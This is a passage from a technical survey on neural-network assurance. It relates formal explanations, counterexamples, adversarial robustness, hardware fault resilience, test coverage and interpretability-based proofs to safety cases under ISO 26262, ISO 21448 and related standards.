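All of the proved circuits held, as their proofs guaranteed. The sampled searches took less than a second. Their results were poor partly because the greedy search keeps removing components as long as the circuit stays within the tolerance at the sampled points, which leaves little margin for other inputs. Sampling with a stricter tolerance might have produced more reliable circuits with little computation, though without a guarantee.

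The patching experiments gave similar results. Circuits that passed with zero patching held over the full range of patched values in 38% to 58% of cases, and those that passed with mean patching did so in 33% to 63%. The proved circuits were about the same size, and for the digits they were smaller (17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 for zero patching). Finding a proved circuit took up to an hour and a half on average, depending on the dataset.

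Minimality is harder to establish for circuits than for sets of inputs. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with six components that each output a bit. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 (exclusive or). The first component outputs x2, which is also the network's correct output. The second and third both output x1, so they cancel out. The circuit made of these three components matches the network, and removing any one of them breaks the match. But removing the second and third together leaves the first, which matches the network by itself, so a search that removes components one at a time would stop at three when one is enough.

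This can't happen with sufficient explanations, because fixing another input never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Adding a component to a circuit, however, can break it, as adding only the second component to the first does here. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components can't break a circuit if the circuit's proof covers both inputs and patching, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of possible component values is also possible. The greedy search then finds a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed, though a different circuit may be smaller. The last condition is hard to meet, since components that process the same input usually have related values.

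### Objections to formal explanations

An explanation that includes 452 of an image's 784 pixels is too large to explain much. The set is this large partly because a pixel stays in it when the verifier times out, whether or not the pixel matters. De Palma and colleagues propose putting pixels with counterexamples in a separate group, and another response is to divide the image into blocks. But the network's output may also depend on small contributions from hundreds of pixels, in which case a short list would be wrong.

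An explanation that consists of a small set of pixels may not mean much to a person. Researchers usually measure these explanations by size, and Bassan and colleagues call it a common assumption that smaller ones are easier to interpret. In an example from De Palma and colleagues, the pixels with counterexamples suggest how to turn one digit into another, but a few pictures are weak evidence that users would understand the network better. Testing that would take an experiment with people. This is less of a problem for tables of data, where each input has a name. An engineer can act on the finding that x1 alone determines an answer, or that a loan decision depends only on income.

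Another objection is that the free inputs can take unrealistic combinations of values. Suppose that x1 and x2 always add up to 1.2 in practice. Fixing x2 at 0.3 then fixes x1 at 0.9, so x2 alone would determine the answer at a, even though it doesn't over the full range. An explanation proved sufficient over a large region is still sufficient for the realistic inputs inside it, so unrealistic values may make the explanation larger than necessary but not insufficient. However, a proof that an explanation is minimal may rest on counterexamples that would never occur, and the scores behind a Shapley value can come from similarly unrealistic combinations.

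The most serious limitation is scale. The largest network De Palma and colleagues tested has 17 million parameters, and although its developers trained it for verification, an explanation takes over an hour. Researchers reply that their methods will improve as verifiers do. Better verifiers will probably shorten each query, but the number of queries is a separate problem. At one second per query, freeing the pixels of a one-megapixel photograph one by one would take more than 11 days. Additive models avoid this by restricting what the network can represent, and freeing pixels in blocks avoids it but gives a coarser answer. Language models take discrete words as input, so researchers would also first have to decide what it means to free a word.

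## What evidence for one purpose shows about another

A single verified explanation or fault-injection study of a neural network can take many hours of computing, so engineers will want to reuse evidence gathered for one question to answer another. Some of these inferences are sound, but others seem sound only because both questions involve the same network and tools.

### From counterexamples to explanations

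A counterexample to local robustness shows that changing certain inputs can change the answer. A set of inputs is a flip set if varying them within the permitted range, with all others held fixed, can change the answer. A flip set is minimal if no smaller part of it can do the same. Someone with many counterexamples might infer that they know which inputs the answer depends on.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) supports this inference with a proof that, for any single input, the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flip sets, and vice versa. A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each. The proof builds on a result from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems. If a set S of fixed features misses some flip set entirely, every feature in that flip set is free, so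 the answer can change and S is not sufficient. If S contains a member of every flip set, the free features never include a whole flip set, so the answer can't change.

The loan example from the previous section has three features. The applicant's score is 1 point above the approval threshold, and freeing features can lower it as follows:

| Free features | Largest fall in the score | Can the decision change? |
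|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | No |
| Age, or debt | 0.4 | No |
| Age and debt | 0.8 | No |
| Income and age | 1.3 | Yes |
| Income and debt | 1.3 | Yes |

The minimal flip sets are {income, age} and {income, debt}. Income is in both, so it is a sufficient explanation by itself. An explanation without income needs both age and debt. The theorem also works in reverse. Any set that shares a member with both explanations, {income} and {age, debt}, must contain income and at least one of age and debt, and the smallest such sets are the two flip sets. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) works through a small rule-based classifier with the same pattern.

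The theorem also accounts for the explanations of answer A at point a. If each input may change by 0.35, producing B requires changing both, so fixing either one is enough to guarantee A. If each may change by 0.5 or more, changing x1 alone can produce B, so every explanation must include x1. Huang and Marques-Silva proved in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) that the relation holds within any such distance limit.

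*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves an earlier theorem that is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns sets of feature values that force an answer wherever they occur. In the example network, x1 = 0.9 forces A and x1 = 0.2 forces B. The theorem states that a set forcing one answer and a set forcing another always give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would match both sets and have to receive two answers. Huang and Marques-Silva note that the theorem doesn't readily apply to explanations of a single prediction.

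The 2019 experiments used small networks that told two digits apart, and allowed only a patch of black or white pixels to change. For one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels. Keeping any one of them unchanged guaranteed that the network would output 5, so all 20 had to change for it to output 6.

In practice, the tester may not have found every minimal flip set, which this inference requires. A tester who had found only {income, age} could conclude that age alone was a sufficient explanation, although changing income and debt reverses the decision. Gradient attacks usually change almost every pixel, so the resulting counterexample shows only that each sufficient explanation contains at least one of those pixels, which is nearly useless. A counterexample that changes a single feature is much more informative because, as *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) notes, that feature belongs to every sufficient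 explanation.

A verifier can supply the missing flip sets as the search needs them. In a loop like the one in the 2019 paper, a program proposes the smallest hitting set of the flip sets found so far, and the verifier checks whether those features guarantee the answer. If they don't, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the program reduces to a new flip set. In the loan example, a program that has found only {income, age} might propose age. The verifier would then return a counterexample that changes income and debt. Income is the only feature in both flip sets, and the verifier can prove it sufficient.

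The program always tries the smallest candidate, so the first one to pass is a smallest explanation. The number of flip sets can grow exponentially, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this approach is often faster than computing a smallest explanation directly.

Complete results can also show that a feature doesn't matter. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears in some minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal flip set. If a lender proves that no minimal flip set for a decision contains age, then no minimal explanation of that decision contains age either.

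The inference from explanations back to failures is weaker. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that both can come from the same optimisation problem, which is to find a nearby input that gets a different answer. The nearest such input to a is (0.58, 0.62). It helps to explain the network's answer at a, but it isn't an error, because B is the correct answer there.

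### From robustness to resilience

Another inference is that training a network against adversarial examples should also help it tolerate hardware faults. The premise is that such training makes the network's answers less sensitive to disturbances, and a corrupted weight is also a disturbance.

This is right for some small faults. If the weight 2 in the first hidden unit drops to 1.8, the unit's input at a falls by 0.18, exactly as if x1 had dropped by 0.09. The second unit stays off in both cases. The proof that the answer is A for every ε below 0.32 therefore also covers any value of this weight between about 1.29 and 2.71. It doesn't cover a flipped sign bit, which changes the weight to −2, or a flip in bit 30, which changes it to 0.

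Robustness does not generally imply resilience, because robustness depends only on the outputs that a network computes, while resilience also depends on how its weights produce them. Suppose we multiply both incoming weights of h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The network still gives the same score for every input, so every result about its robustness to changed inputs still holds. Now suppose a fault lowers the outgoing weight by 0.1. In the original network, the weight drops from 1 to 0.9, the score at a is 0.85 and the answer is still A. In the rescaled network, the weight drops from 0.1 to 0, the score is −0.5 and the answer is B.

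Experiments suggest that adversarial training may even reduce resilience. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, some of them with PGD examples at ε = 0.3. They then set growing shares of the weights to 0, which imitates a permanent fault. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the others, and the gap became noticeable above 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel show this comparison as a graph and give exact figures only for the adversarially trained networks:

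| Weights stuck at 0 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% | 91.17% |
| 40% | 70.41% | 60.47% |
| 80% | 11.80% | 11.33% |

These averages come from only five runs. At 40% faults, the standard deviation for ordinary images was 31.10 points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 39 points on either side of the average. The adversarially trained networks also had five extra rounds of training, which might explain some of the difference.

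Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the boundary between answers away from the training data, and that faults then push it back. This could explain why a network loses its robustness to attacks, but not why it loses ordinary accuracy sooner than a network whose boundary started closer to the data.

Other studies found effects in the same direction. Dangarikar and Merkel cite work by Tsai and colleagues in which adversarial training made fully connected networks more vulnerable to changed weights. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) also found that adversarial robustness lowered fault tolerance, and attributed this to overfitting. But adding noise to the inputs, gradients or weights during training raised fault tolerance. The effect therefore seems to depend on which disturbances the training used, and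 "robust training" is too broad a category to support inferences about fault tolerance.

There is better evidence for training a network on the faults it will encounter in use. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) studied chips that run at low voltage to save energy, which causes errors in the memory holding the weights. During training, they flipped random bits in the weights and limited the weights' size so that the network relied on many weights instead of a few large ones. On CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, this allowed energy savings of roughly 20% while reducing accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

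Training networks against bit flips chosen to do the most damage kept the error rate to 26.22% with up to 320 such flips, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected network. Training on random flips also gave surprisingly good protection against chosen ones. But networks trained on the errors recorded from one memory did not tolerate the error patterns of other memories or voltages, so evidence of resilience on one chip may not apply to another.

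There is also little support for inferring robustness from resilience. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) concludes that modern networks may have some inherent tolerance of internal faults without much tolerance of faulty inputs.

The verification method transfers better than the results do. A verifier can hold the input fixed and treat a weight as the variable. At a, the score is 0.9·w − 0.8 for any value w of the first weight that keeps the unit on, so the answer is A whenever w is above about 0.89. Dangarikar and Merkel cite work by Weng and colleagues that calculates such safe regions of weight values for whole networks. The engineer can then prove resilience to changed weights directly instead of inferring it from a proof about changed inputs.

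### From coverage to fault detection

Tests a and b activate both hidden units, and each sign fault from the injection campaign changed the answer on the test that activates the affected unit. These results do not show that tests which activate every neuron will detect every problem in a network.

A fault in a neuron's outgoing weight can be detected only when the neuron is active, because a weight multiplied by 0 has no effect, whatever its value. This is why h1's sign fault is invisible at b.

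The condition doesn't apply to incoming weights, because a fault in one can switch on a unit that should be off. At b, raising the first unit's weight from 2 to 32 turns h1 on and changes the answer, although h1 is 0 in the healthy network. Neuron coverage measured on the healthy network would not reflect b's ability to detect this fault.

Activating a neuron is also not enough to make a hardware fault change the answer. If h1's outgoing weight drops from 1 to 0.5, the score at a drops from 1.0 to 0.25, but the answer is still A. A tester will notice the fault by comparing scores with those of a healthy copy, but not by comparing answers alone.

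When scores are available, a and b work well as a hardware test because, in exact arithmetic, changing any single weight or bias in the example network changes the score on at least one of them. Two faults can still cancel out. For example, if the first unit's weight for x1 drops from 2 to 1.9 and its weight for x2 rises from −1 to −0.7, the scores on a and b stay the same.

Yet the network gives the wrong answer on about 10% of the square, and a and b reveal none of these errors. A hardware test compares the network with a healthy copy of itself, which is a nearly perfect oracle for hardware faults, but the copy follows the same wrong rule. At (0.35, 0.3), both output B when the correct answer is A. Detecting that error requires a test input where the network is wrong and an oracle that gives the correct answer for the task.

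The same point can be a good hardware test. The sign fault in h1's outgoing weight changes the score at (0.35, 0.3) from −0.1 to −0.9, so a tester comparing scores would notice the fault even though the expected answer is wrong.

Designers of tests for neural-network hardware use this distinction. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, considered buyers of a ready-made network design who can't see its parameters. The seller supplies test inputs with their expected outputs. Luo and colleagues select some of these inputs from the training data and generate others with gradients, aiming to activate as many parameters as possible and make any change in them affect the output. Parameter coverage is useful here because it shows which corrupted values the tests could expose. The experiments on language models and image classifiers showed a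 much weaker link between coverage and wrong decisions.

### From explanation to assurance

Zhang and Li doubt that explanations of single predictions or pictures of what individual layers respond to do much to assure safety, though they call better interpretability a crucial need for industry.

The example network supports their doubt. The explanation "x1 = 0.9 is enough for answer A" covers only a vertical line through the square, which has no area. It exposed the defect at (0.9, 1), but if all the answers along that line had been correct, it would have given almost no assurance about the rest of the square. Explanations of single predictions are therefore better at finding problems than at showing that there are none.

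Global explanations are more promising, and researchers tried them early on safety-critical networks. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) extracted rules from a network that flew on a modified NASA F-15 and kept learning during flight to compensate for failures. The network divides its input space into cells and assigns each input to the cell with the nearest centre. For each cell, their program collects the training inputs that fall into it and records the lowest and highest value of every variable. These ranges form a rule such as "if the speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, and the altitude, angle of attack and sideslip are within certain ranges, then the outputs are within these ranges".

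An engineer can compare such rules with the requirements. For example, speed and altitude never reach 0 in flight, so a rule whose range includes 0 may mean the network started from a bad initial setting. The rules can also show whether the outputs change smoothly between regions, which may be an aim nobody has written as a precise requirement.

The weak premise is that the rules describe the network accurately. On Iris, a standard set of 150 flower measurements, the rules and the network agreed on only 82% of classifications. Darrah and colleagues hadn't yet established how accurate the rules were on flight data. The cells have slanted boundaries, but the rules describe boxes drawn around the training data, so some inputs may fit none of them. A speed of Mach 0.7739, for example, fits none of the three rules printed in the paper. Darrah and colleagues suggest checking the rules with a formal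 method, but this would prove properties of the rules, not of the aircraft's network. The network could also change after the rules are extracted.

Exact rules do not have this problem. The example network outputs A exactly when x2 is less than both 2·x1 − 0.5 and 1.5·x1 − 0.25. Compared with the intended rule, this rule is wrong in two triangles. One has corners (0, 0), (0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) and an area of 1/16, and the other has corners (0.5, 0.5), (5/6, 1) and (1, 1) and an area of 1/24. The network's accuracy over the whole square is therefore 1 − 1/16 − 1/24 = 43/48, or 89.6%. Knowing the exact rule makes it possible to prove the network's accuracy, which no number of test runs could do.

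*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers received a short list of numbers and had to return the largest. Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Proofs based on how the models found the largest number took much less computation. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds.

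A proof therefore tests the explanation as well as the network, because the bound derived from an explanation will be poor if the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this test to networks trained to combine permutations of five items. Their explanation of the mechanism gave proofs that took about a third as long as checking every input. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues got no useful bound from earlier published explanations of the same kind of network.

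These are the best cases of explanation contributing to assurance, but the tasks are tiny and have exact specifications. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no apparent structure accumulate through a model and loosen the bound, a problem that will probably be worse in larger models. Nobody has a formula for "contains a pedestrian" like the one for "is the largest number", so a comparable proof for a perception network would have to establish a narrower property than accuracy.

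### Keeping the evidence apart in an assurance case

Zhang and Li report that ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, requires a safety case, which is an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development shows they are satisfied. A safety case is one form of assurance case. The main advantage of assurance cases here is that each piece of evidence has to support a stated claim, which makes it harder to use a result for a purpose it doesn't serve.

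Suppose a manufacturer has a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. Part of its case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Purpose | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Slight changes in pixel values don't hide a pedestrian | Proofs for 1,800 of 2,000 test images | The other 200 images, and changes larger than ε, such as fog |
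| Failure resilience | A random memory fault rarely hides a pedestrian | No missed pedestrians in 10,000 trials with one flipped bit | A failure rate of up to 0.03%, several faults at once, and faults outside the weights |
| Test completeness | The tests represent the conditions in which the car will drive | At least one test for every pair of weather, light and road conditions | Combinations of three conditions, and hazards nobody has listed |
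| Explanation | The detector relies on the pedestrian and not on the background | Verified explanations of 50 images, mostly within the pedestrian's outline | All other images, and pixels kept only because the verifier timed out |

The percentages in different rows can't be averaged into one safety score because they are shares of different things. The proofs cover 90% of the test images, while the 0.03% is a limit on the share of injected faults that cause a failure. A very good result in one row can't make up for a missing result in another.

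The claims depend on each other, and the case should state how. The robustness proofs assume that the car's network has the same weights that the verifier analysed, so the manufacturer needs a check that detects corrupted weights. The fault-injection result applies only to the kinds of scene in the trials. If the trials included no night scenes, the 0.03% limit doesn't cover driving at night. An explanation can also improve the tests. If the detector turns out to rely on the white stripes of a crossing, an engineer should add tests with pedestrians on unmarked roads. The results of those tests, not the explanation, would support the claim that the detector works there.

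The evidence in all four rows together doesn't show that the car is safe. The safety case also needs an argument about the system around the network, for example that a radar will trigger the brakes if the camera misses someone. That argument has to address common causes of failure, such as heavy rain that affects both sensors.

### What the standards cover

The main documents on road vehicles make a similar division. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including random hardware faults, so fault-injection results belong mainly under it. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera performs poorly in glare, so evidence about robustness and driving-scenario coverage belongs there. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with AI in road vehicles and considers both insufficient outputs and hardware errors. It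 is a publicly available specification, which has lower status than a full international standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper sets separate objectives for explainability and for learning assurance, which includes data quality and the robustness of the trained model. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and is guidance rather than law. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. It was still a draft in early 2025.

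ISO and IEC have also published more general documents. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to assess it with formal methods. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI, including the option of protecting an AI system with a conventional safety function. Coverage criteria appear in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, the technical report on testing mentioned earlier.

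A manufacturer that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 can use the resulting proofs in the robustness row of its case and as part of its argument under ISO 21448. It needs separate evidence for the random hardware faults in ISO 26262. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, highly recommends formal methods for systems with demanding safety requirements. But a proof supports only the property it establishes, so proving that the network tolerates noisy images doesn't meet a requirement about memory faults.
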